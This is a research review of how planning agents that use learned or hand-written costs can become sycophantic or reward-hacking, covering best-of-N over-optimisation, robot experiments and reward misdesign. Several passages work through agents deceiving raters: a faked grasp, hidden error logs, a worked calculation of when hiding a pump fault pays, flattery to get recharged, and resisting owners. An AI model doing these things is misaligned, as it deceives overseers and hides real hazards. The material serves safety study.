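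The OLMo 3 result falls in between. It involved a language model, but developers could naturally train a critic the same way, by teaching it to favour one source's behaviour over another's. For example, a developer might train a critic to prefer an experienced engineer's reports to a novice's. If the engineer also defers more to managers, the critic could learn to assign deference a low cost even though no rater ever rewarded it. Nobody has tested whether critics pick up hidden habits this way.

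Shapira and colleagues' condition is harder to apply to a planner, because it is relative to a base policy. Its averages are taken over the answers a particular model would give, so the same reward model can make one chatbot more sycophantic and another less so. A planner has no earlier version of itself to stay close to, so the nearest equivalent to a base policy is whatever proposes its candidate plans.

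Shapira and colleagues' result for picking the best of N answers applies almost unchanged to a planner that samples N plans and keeps the best. Each plan's weight is proportional to U^(N−1), where U is the share of plans that score no higher than it does. When N is 100, a plan at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.37 and one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.00003, so only the very top of the ranking matters. A cost function learned from ratings increases flattery if flattering plans are over-represented at the top. A robot arm that samples random movements will propose hardly any flattering plans, so the cost function has little flattery to amplify. If a language model writes the plans, as in Meta's planner that describes plans in sentences, the plans inherit its sycophancy, and a cost function that could reject flattery can do so only if some of the plans are honest.

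LeCun's preferred method, which adjusts a plan step by step to lower its cost, depends even less on where the plan started. It also lacks the penalty for moving away from the first proposal that limits the score's influence in preference tuning. The average cost of flattering plans therefore matters much less than the cost of the best one the agent can reach. Even if flattering plans scored badly on average, the agent would still flatter the manager if one of them had the lowest cost of all.

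## What planning does with a cost learned from people

A planner looks for the plan with the lowest cost, so if a cost learned from people's ratings is too low for some plan, the planner may well find that plan. Preference tuning also pushes a language model towards high scores, but usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If planning exploits errors in the ratings more than tuning does, LeCun's agents could become more sycophantic than chatbots that learned from the same raters.

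Language models offer some evidence on this, because picking the best of many answers is a simple kind of search, as LeCun accepts in his conversation with Manyika. He wants agents to search in a continuous space of abstract descriptions instead of words. A planner could then adjust its plan in much finer steps, and would probably fit it more closely to the score, including the score's errors.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

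Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans using a score with small random errors. The plan with the best score is the one with the most favorable error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner looks about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 plans, it looks about 3.9 points better.

When the plans differ in quality, the search finds some real quality along with the luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the split. Let X be a plan's true quality and Z the error, so that the score is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

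expected X = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and error vary equally, half of any score is error on average. The best-scoring of 100 plans then scores about 3.5 on average but is worth only about 1.8. A planner that scored plans by their true quality would have found one worth about 2.5. The chosen plan is still better on average than one picked at random, and in this simple case more searching always helps.

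More searching can do harm when a learned score's errors grow on plans unlike those it was learned from. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is better without limit. They had seen tuned models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Neither kind of error is sycophantic in itself, since a random error is as likely to favour a rude plan as a flattering one. Sycophancy requires an error that consistently favours flattery, and searching through more plans increases its effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, which gives agreement a bonus of 0.4. Suppose also that half of the candidate plans flatter the listener, and that everything else in the score varies with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that picks at random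 flatters 50% of the time. If it picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans, it flatters about 65% of the time, and this rises to 73% with 100 plans and 83% with 10,000.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers can detect a learned score rising while true quality falls only if they also measure true quality, which is expensive if people have to judge it. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized a language model to score highly on one of the smaller models and tracked its score from the gold model.

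They did this by picking the best of n answers and, separately, by reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method had moved the language model from its starting behaviour with a distance d, the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. For the best of n answers,

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so 1,000 answers give a distance of about 2.4 and 60,000 give about 3.2. The gold score R followed these curves:

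best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α stands for the early gain and β for the later damage. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score for the best of n peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and drops to 0.66 when n is 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

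Using larger reward models and training them on more comparisons reduced the damage from over-optimisation. A larger language model started with better answers but over-optimised by about the same amount. A penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The researchers also compared searching with training. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so distance is a poor way to compare the two. At equal scores on the small reward model, the two methods had similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This is slight evidence that searching is worse.

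Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found little sign of a difference between picking the best of N answers and shifting a model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers, which is what preference tuning does in its ideal form. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and derived a formula that also accounts for how much preference data the small reward models learned from. The formula held for both methods and explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

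The rise and fall also appears in recent work on choosing among answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows it for the standard method of picking the best of N answers, and builds on the idea that the problem comes from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that this method over-optimises when N is large. It also cites a result that training a model by preference tuning can fail in the same way if the score contains rare but very large errors.

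Experiments with a gold model measure how far the learned score departs from the rater's judgement. They can't show whether that judgement is wrong, because the gold model defines what counts as good. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, and it is a serious one for sycophancy, because much of the problem lies in the raters' own errors. If a plant manager likes to hear that his pump is sound, a perfect copy of his judgement will also score reassurance highly. More data and larger reward models would make the copy more accurate, but they wouldn't make the agent more honest.

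Searching amplifies whatever scores well, and that can be the truth. When Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to choose among up to 32 ordinary answers, two kinds of sycophancy became less common.

### Robots that search with a flawed score

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested searching on a simulated robot arm. A trained policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best score. The score was a hand-written formula that gave equal weight to safety and progress. The researchers deliberately put errors into the predictions, for instance by misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres. Over 60 tasks, the results were:

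| | One proposal | Best of 75, accurate predictions | Best of 75, flawed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Searching with flawed predictions still helped slightly, but most of the gain in safety disappeared. On some tasks, searching through more proposals made the robot do worse. When it had to hand over a can of soda, its success rate fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out these cases after seeing the results, and the soda figures come from only ten attempts each, so the overall figures are a better guide.

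The researchers also counted how often the robot would choose an unsafe action if it rejected every action that it predicted to be unsafe. With misplaced objects, the count rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75, because the larger search found more unsafe actions that the robot predicted to be safe. LeCun's guardrails would have the same weakness, even as strict constraints.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far because it tested planners with rewards learned from human preferences. None of the scores discussed above came from people. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, samples many variations on its actions, and moves towards those with high scores. Crowdworkers supplied the preference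 labels for two simulated bodies that run or hop. For two robot-arm tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, some labels came from people and others were synthetic.

Searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%. With human labels, the planner opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, although the policy it started from had opened it in 10 of 10. The damage persisted when the planner used a learned world model and when the reward model scored images, which brings the experiment closer to LeCun's design.

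The usual check, testing the reward models on comparisons held back from training, would not have revealed the problem, because the models matched the labels 75% to 97% of the time. This fits Byrnes's argument that a planner seeks out a network's rare mistakes. Bakshi and Bose also prove that if the errors vary more across the proposed plans than the scores do, nobody can guarantee that searching will improve on the starting policy.

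The experiment shows that searching with a reward learned from ratings can ruin a competent policy, but it compares the planner with a policy that only imitated recordings. A policy trained on the same reward might have failed too. Khattar and colleagues describe such a failure in work by Luo and colleagues, who trained robot policies against a learned critic that judged images. After training, the robots acted on the wrong object more often because the critic scored some of these failures above successes.

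In theory, either planning or training could do more to exploit errors in a learned cost. A planner searches anew in every situation, so it can exploit an error that occurs only there. A trained policy uses the same parameters in every situation and may never learn to exploit a rare error. But Gao and colleagues point out that picking the best of n samples stays close to the original model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. A long training run can therefore go much further than a few seconds of planning.

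On present evidence, how hard the agent optimises probably matters more than whether it does so by planning or in training. A planner does have one practical advantage. Once someone corrects its cost function, its next plan uses the corrected version, while a trained policy has to be retrained. The quick mode in LeCun's design loses some of this advantage because it copies what the planner did before the correction.

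### Planners that learned from human feedback

Planners are good at finding errors in a reward model, and some researchers use this to improve the model before the agent acts. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used a world model to generate hypothetical behaviour and asked a user to label it as good, neutral or unsafe. Their method searched for behaviour with the highest predicted reward, behaviour with the lowest, behaviour that several reward models scored differently, and behaviour unlike anything the user had already labelled.

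In one task, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. A few demonstrations had shown it moving up and to the right to reach the goal. The reward model wrongly extended the pattern, giving high scores to places even further up and to the right, so the planner proposed the far corner of the map when it searched for the highest reward. The user labelled the corner neutral, which corrected the error before the agent moved.

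After this training, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap, even when it started nearby from a new position. Agents whose users had labelled only real behaviour from the training environment failed 75% of the time. The method did no better than the alternatives when the starting position stayed the same.

The user in these experiments was a program that calculated its labels from the true reward. It had no opinions to flatter and could not be fooled, so the experiments can't show whether the agent would please a person at the expense of truth.

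*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the method with real people. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide video for the world model. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each one. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom when the agent came too close to the edge. The reward model learned to predict the height of the curve from a single frame.

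The planner simulated 128 random routes of 100 steps, followed the one with the highest predicted reward for 50 steps, then planned again. It ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training the planner involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them slips by the contractors while they explored.

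In a second arena, the ordinary agent received its reward through the distance between two movable blocks. It learned to game this reward by pushing the blocks apart, which kept the reward permanently high, and hardly learned to collect apples. The planner mostly left the blocks alone, because the contractors had marked getting close to them as bad. The two agents had different rewards, so this isn't a fair comparison of training with planning.

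The planner also exploited a part of its reward that was written by hand rather than learned from the contractors. The contractors' curves were highest next to an apple, so the best plan would have been to stand beside one forever. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100. The agent received it when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when the agent ate an apple and the apple vanished. Sometimes the agent instead walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, then looked back and did it again, collecting the bonus each time.

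The reward model also made mistakes, and occasionally missed an apple in plain view. As in Bakshi and Bose's experiment, the usual check was a poor guide to the agent's performance. That check was the reward model's error on held-back curves, and it fell short partly because the agent got into situations that the labelled clips didn't cover.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, asked people for reasons as well as choices. Their agent drives a car in a racing game. They recorded 600 games to train the world model. A person then drove inside this learned simulator for five minutes, sometimes going off the road on purpose, to provide clips for 500 comparisons. For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe, and chose between them only if both were. Answering all 500 took about 66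 minutes.

The reward model learned from these answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, with a target probability that depended on the reason for the preference. If only one clip was safe, the target for preferring it was 1. If both were safe, the target for the preferred clip was 0.75, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. Training stops pushing the scores apart once they differ by that much. With a target of 1, training keeps pushing them apart, so the score comes to depend more on safety than on speed.

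The resulting planner drove on the grass significantly less than planners trained on plain preferences, but it covered less track than the best of those planners. When a second person labelled the comparisons, the car stayed off the grass completely and earned an average return of 2,086. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward earned about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

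Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong answers. The planner still performed well when the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. When the wrong answers concerned unsafe clips, it still behaved somewhat cautiously at an error rate of 10%, but it failed once the rate passed about 15%. The researchers added these errors artificially, so the tests are weak evidence about the effect of a bias that all raters share.

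The second labeller's answers are a small example of how a rater's opinion gets into a plan. The two labellers disagreed on only 2% of the safety-related comparisons they both answered, and on 23% of the others. The second was more lenient about clips of the car at the very edge of the road, and the car trained on the second labeller's answers approached the edge slightly more often. The researchers think this leniency was the likely cause.

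None of these three studies measured whether the agent put pleasing its raters ahead of truth, and it had little opportunity to do so. The human labellers judged short clips by simple rules, and the world models contained no people whose reactions the agent could predict. The studies are good evidence that planners can learn physical tasks from ratings, and that people can correct some errors before an agent acts on them. However, Rahtz and colleagues warn that their method depends on people recognizing unsafe behaviour, and that future systems may find ways of tampering that people can't recognize.

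### Fooling the rater

An agent can mislead its raters even if it knows nothing about them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by having people choose between pairs of short clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour, and could teach a complex new movement with about an hour of their time. Gao and colleagues cite a failure from OpenAI's account of this work, in which a robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it in a flat video.

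The reward model may have predicted perfectly what the raters would approve of. This makes the false grasp harder to discover than the imagined grasps in Sommer and Schilling's simulations, which failed visibly when the robot tried them. The false grasp gets a good rating every time, so the agent's records contain no failure to learn from. A tester could expose it by changing what the rater sees, for instance filming the same attempt from the side.

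The hand learned its trick by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever movements happen to score well. Planning may well be riskier than training for this kind of error, because a planner might find the trick sooner. If its world model can predict the video and its cost copies the raters' judgement, it can find a false grasp before it has ever tried one.

Raters can also be misled when they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an example in which an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages from the log, so a rater who sees an empty log has to guess whether everything went well or the agent hid an error. In the paper, p_H is the probability that the rater suspects a hidden error.

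Suppose that the rater gives a successful installation 1, an openly reported failure 0 and a hidden failure −1. (These values are invented.) An empty log then earns

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−1) = 1 − 2p_H

This is positive whenever p_H is below 0.5, so the agent does better by hiding a failure than by reporting it. The rater considers hiding a failure worse than failing, but still rewards it because he can't tell when it has happened.

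A more suspicious rater would discourage hiding but would also lower the ratings of honest agents. If p_H is 0.3, a successful installation that leaves an empty log gets a rating of only 0.4. The agent could raise its rating to 1 by filling the log with proof of its success, even if nobody needed the proof.

In LeCun's design, the cost function receives the agent's estimate of the state of the world, which can include a failure that the log leaves out. This extra information would help if the raters had judged only openly reported failures, since the critic might learn that any failure is bad. But if the training data include hidden failures that raters mistook for successes, the extra information does harm, because the critic can then learn which failures get good ratings.

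### A rating one month later

The chemical plant manager rated reassurance above an honest report about his pump because he rated the conversation as soon as it ended. Suppose the critic instead predicts the rating he will give a month later, by which time the bearing will have failed unless someone has replaced it. LeCun's formula for training the critic allows any delay, although today's robot planners look only seconds ahead.

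After a month, the manager rates plan A, the honest report, 0.9 because it saved his pump. He rates plan B, the reassurance, 0.05. If the cost is 1 minus the rating, A has a cost of 0.1 and B has a cost of 0.95, so the agent reports the fault. The manager's character hasn't changed, and the cost still depends only on his approval. The agent is honest because the manager will know about the fault by the time he gives his rating.

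But there may also be a plan C, in which the agent reassures him and hides the fault as well. It could move most of the work to a standby pump and leave the vibration readings out of its reports. If he still suspects nothing after a month, he gives the agent 0.95, slightly more than for the honest report, because he never had to hear bad news. If he finds out, he gives it 0.05. Let p be the probability that the concealment holds. The expected rating is then

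0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

which is higher than 0.9 when p is above 0.85/0.9, or about 0.944. At a p of 0.9, the agent tells the truth. At 0.97, it hides the fault.

Looking further ahead therefore removes simple flattery but can reward concealment. As an agent gets better at controlling what the manager sees, it gets closer to the threshold. Even plan B could work if the bearing might outlast the month. If the manager would give 0.95 to an agent whose reassurance still looked correct, the same formula applies, with p as the probability that the bearing lasts. A longer delay would make discovery more likely under either plan, but each rating the critic learns from would also arrive later.

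Harsher punishment helps little because the scale stops at 0. If the manager gave 0 for a concealment he discovered, the threshold would rise only from 0.944 to 0.947. If the scale went down to −5 and he gave that instead, the threshold would be about 0.992.

These calculations use the true p, but in practice the agent's world model has to estimate it, and a planner that compares many ways of hiding the fault will tend to choose one whose p it has overestimated. Suppose there are 100 such plans, each with a true p of 0.85, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.975, which is above the threshold, so the agent hides the fault. It predicts a rating of about 0.93 but gets about 0.82 on average. It would have done better, even by its own cost function, to tell the manager about the bearing.

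## What hand-written costs give up

A designer who worries about flattery could do without ratings altogether. Engineers would write every cost term as a formula over things that instruments can measure, and the critic, if there was one, would only forecast those terms. For the agent that advises the plant manager about his pump, the whole cost might be

C = 1 if the bearing passes 90 degrees, plus 0.2 for a shutdown

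Suppose the bearing is overheating. If the agent reports the fault (plan A), the manager stops the pump for repair and the cost is 0.2. If it reassures him (plan B), the pump keeps running, the bearing passes 90 degrees and the cost is 1. The agent therefore reports the fault, even if the manager resents it. The formula has no term for his opinion, which an engineer can confirm by reading one line, so it passes the belief-changing test.

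Now suppose the bearing has a crack that gives off no heat. Plan A still costs 0.2, because the manager would still stop the pump. Plan B costs 0, so the agent keeps quiet and the pump eventually breaks.

The agent falsely tells the manager that there is no crack because that answer lowers its cost by keeping the pump running, not to please him. If he is confident that nothing is wrong, the answer looks like flattery because it is what he hoped to hear. If he suspects a crack and is about to stop the pump, the agent gives the same answer, even though it contradicts him. An agent trained on ratings would tend to agree with him in both cases.

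A designer who thinks of cracks can add a term that penalizes vibration, or one that penalizes the breakdown itself, whatever causes it. The second is better, but the agent would have to predict a breakdown that may be weeks away, and today's planners can't predict nearly that far ahead.

### Wants that have no formula

Besides a working pump, the manager wants his adviser to give him explanations he can follow, warnings early enough to be useful, and bad news in a considerate tone. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a considerate tone. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both have to turn their goals into something they can implement, and what they write may differ from what they want.

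*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure meant to let non-experts write a reward as a weighted sum. The designer lists the goals of a task, asks why each one matters until only fundamental goals are left, and then finds something measurable to stand for each. For a car journey, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, which a clock can measure. No instrument measures a passenger's discomfort, so Shi and Knox suggest using the passenger's satisfaction as a stand-in. Even a carefully hand-designed reward can therefore depend on a person's rating when a goal concerns how somebody feels.

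Human choices also set the weights. A person compares made-up journeys, and each choice rules out some of the possible weights. If she prefers a trip that takes 10 minutes longer and costs $4 less, then the weight on a dollar must be more than 2.5 times the weight on a minute. Her choices can't add new terms to the formula, and anyone can read the finished version.

A designer could instead leave out whatever is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this does harm. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective covers only J of them (J < L). The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

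Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest of all. The designer has the system maximize only revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and the other two at 7 each (these starting values are invented):

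| | Revenue + engagement | Diversity + well-being | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Partway | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Finish | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the optimization helps, because the designer gains more from revenue and engagement than she loses from the other two. Later the losses outweigh the gains, and she ends up worse off than when she started, even though the score she wrote has risen throughout.

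Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show more generally that, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will end up below it if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens because whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score. The result assumes that utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, that the robot's objective is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, and that the robot never stops optimizing. It also assumes that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

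These assumptions fit a powerful agent much better than they fit a tank controller, which has one valve and can't take resources from anything else the owner values. The theorem also applies to learned costs, since a reward model can miss things too. But raters react to a considerate tone even though they couldn't define it, so a cost learned from their choices may capture some of that tone, which a hand-written cost can't do.

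Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot could keep every omitted attribute as it was, but it would have to know what those attributes are. Or the person could update the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most. They prove that the updates lead to steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. They add that the robot must not hinder the updates. LeCun's configurator could make such updates by changing the weights of fixed terms, but somebody would still have to look at the results and decide what had been neglected. A manager who trusts his pump would see no need to put more weight on cracks.

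### Mistakes in the formula

Designers also make mistakes about things they can measure. The best-known studies of this are a few years old and concern reinforcement learning, but some of their findings apply directly to planners, because a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning. For nine of the reward functions, they could calculate the total reward in two cases: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher total.

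They then calculated how much risk each function would accept. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. A reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. With these values p is 5/6, so the function favours any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in six over a car that doesn't move. None of the nine published functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. One of the nine came from a racing game, which nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.

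Designers have a reason to make penalties this lenient. A learner that is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A planner needs this less because it can predict a crash without having one.

The check took only the formulas and some arithmetic, and anyone could have done it before a car moved. This is an advantage of hand-written costs. A tester can also compare two journeys under a learned cost, but a formula shows what its designer has left out. Looking for missing terms is one of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues recommend. Their advice hadn't changed the field much by the time *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the design of driving rewards still got too little attention. The review extends its criticisms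 to the objectives in modular driving systems.

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this practice by giving a very simple task to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students. In the task, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and it should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm and set a reward for each of four states.

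A correct answer was to give 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. But 53% of the participants submitted rewards that failed to describe the task, mostly because they went wrong when the food and water were far apart. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best strategy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. The participant had ranked the states by how good they seemed and hadn't considered how the rewards would add up. Of the 30 participants, 83% reasoned this way at some point.

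Booth and colleagues checked each reward by value iteration, which calculates nearly the best possible behaviour from a complete model of the grid. Weak learning therefore can't explain the failures, and a perfect planner with the same reward would also stand at the water. The study covered only one artificial task, so the 53% is weak evidence of how often designers fail elsewhere.

Trial and error can also make a formula reflect the designer's approval. She watches the agent, changes a weight when she dislikes something it does, and repeats this until the behaviour looks right. If she judges a roof-patching drone by photographs of the tidy side, she will stop adjusting the weights when that side looks good. In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 other experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function, though the researchers didn't test whether this made the rewards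 reflect approval.

#### More capable agents

A flawed formula may do little harm until the agent gets better at exploiting it. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained networks of very different sizes on each and measured the true reward separately. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain network size.

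In one traffic simulation, the true aim was short journeys, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge a car from a slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose that there are 20 cars and that all of them do 80 km/h if the car merges. If it stops, the other 19 do 90, and the average rises to 85.5 even though one driver never gets home. (The speeds are invented.)

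The other four flawed rewards did not cause this harm. In the Atari game, for example, larger networks rewarded for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible also scored higher, because they flew better. Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed reward and the true one usually rose and fell together across an agent's runs, even when the agent was exploiting the flaw. A designer who checked the formula by looking for this correlation could easily have concluded it was sound.

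Language models also exploit fixed checks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, reports that coding models clearly do so in a setting designed to make it easy.

#### Catching mistakes earlier

Some recent work tries to find bad reward formulas before anyone trains an agent on them. Muslimani and colleagues measure how well a reward's ranking of outcomes matches a person's. In the driving example, a car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. A cautious person would put the parked car higher but agree with the rest of the ranking. Including the successful trip and the certain crash makes four outcomes, which gives six pairs to compare. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a study of 11 practitioners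 on the same hunger-and-thirst task, participants chose rewards that worked 41% more often when they had this score.

A language model could also write the formula. Shi and Knox mention a 2026 paper by Hatgis-Kessell, then under review, that explores reward design with a language model's help and a person's preferences. The formula would be as readable as any other, so an engineer could spot a term for the manager's satisfaction and delete it, but an omission would be harder to notice. If a designer remarks that these bearings never crack, a sycophantic model may agree and leave out the vibration term. The agent would then not report cracks, because the model flattered the designer before the agent was built. This risk is theoretical so far, but it follows from what language models already do in conversation.

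### Simple drives can make flattery useful

The terms that LeCun suggests for a robot's intrinsic cost include low battery, damage to the body and curiosity. Engineers could probably write these terms without any ratings, but Byrnes argues that all three give an agent reasons to resist people. If the robot predicts that its owner might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by getting control of its own power supply. It has similar reasons to resist an owner who might damage it or might not give it enough new things to explore.

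In one of his examples, which is close to sycophancy, a robot might sweet-talk people into recharging it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a flat battery costs 5, and that the owner remembers to recharge the robot 90% of the time, or 98% of the time if it has just praised her cooking. The expected cost is 0.5 without the praise and 0.1 with it, so the robot praises her cooking whether or not it is good. The cost passes the belief-changing test, because a flat battery costs 5 whatever she believes, so only a test of the robot's behaviour would reveal the flattery.

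Byrnes considers two replies. The first is to remove the three terms. He answers that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that almost any other goal would create the same problem, even a useful one such as designing a better solar cell. The second is that people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be excellent colleagues, so we should simply treat the robots well. Byrnes answers that most people also value kindness and respect for norms for their own sake, while a sociopath, who feels hunger and pain too, may return kindness only as long as he benefits from it.

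The second answer is convincing, because a battery term wouldn't keep the robot honest once honesty stopped being useful. The first depends more on what the agent can do. A robot arm that plans only a few seconds ahead can't gain anything by charming its owner. A designer can also install a charging dock, which removes this reason for flattery, although a robot that could foresee being switched off might still have others.

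Another option is a term that penalizes lying. In a later post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes objects that this would penalize getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to lies that it detects. LeCun's design offers a partial answer. Its cost function receives the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. If a formula can read that estimate, it could compare what the agent tells the manager about the bearing with what the agent has inferred, even if no person could catch the lie.

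### A fixed formula and a changing world model

The estimate is a long list of learned features, and their meaning can change as the world model keeps learning. A fixed cost may then end up measuring something other than what it was written to measure.

Suppose one feature starts out equal to the bearing's temperature divided by 100, and the cost applies when that feature passes 0.9, or 90 degrees. Each month's training shrinks the feature's scale by 1%. The world model's predictions don't change, because the rest of the network adjusts. After two years the feature has 79% of its old value at any given temperature, so the same cost formula applies only above about 115 degrees.

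A feature can also disappear from the world model's state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a compressed state may lose information about a hazard or make it hard to audit. A state can contain everything the agent needs to predict its reward and still lack a fact that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. If the world model has never needed to distinguish cracked bearings from sound ones, a hand-written cost term for cracks has no information to use.

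Leventov defended his proposal to slow the world model's learning by arguing that fixed and trainable parts differ only in how fast they change. Engineers can revise a "fixed" cost between versions, so they could update the world model on the same schedule, which would give people time to check the result.

Slow updates would give engineers time to notice a problem but wouldn't remove it. The bearing feature changed by only 1% a month and still ended up badly wrong. Somebody has to recalibrate the formula after each update, and how hard that is depends on what the formula measures. An engineer can put a thermometer on the bearing and find the new threshold in an afternoon. But if the term measures whether the manager has understood a warning, the engineer needs people to judge new examples, and their judgements become part of the cost again.

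Existing planners avoid the problem in two ways. In the first, robots match a photograph of the finished state, using the same network for both sides of the comparison, so both sides change together when engineers retrain it. This works for any goal that a camera can show, but not for one that depends on something hidden, such as a crack inside a bearing.

The other way is to learn, and keep learning, the connection between features and cost. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) cites LeCun's paper as a forerunner of its planner, which aims for high reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. A network trained on records of what actually happened predicts the safety cost from the learned state. The planner simulates many action sequences and discards those with a predicted cost above the limit. If too few remain, it favours the sequences with the lowest predicted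 cost. The planner achieved almost zero safety cost on a set of simulated tasks.

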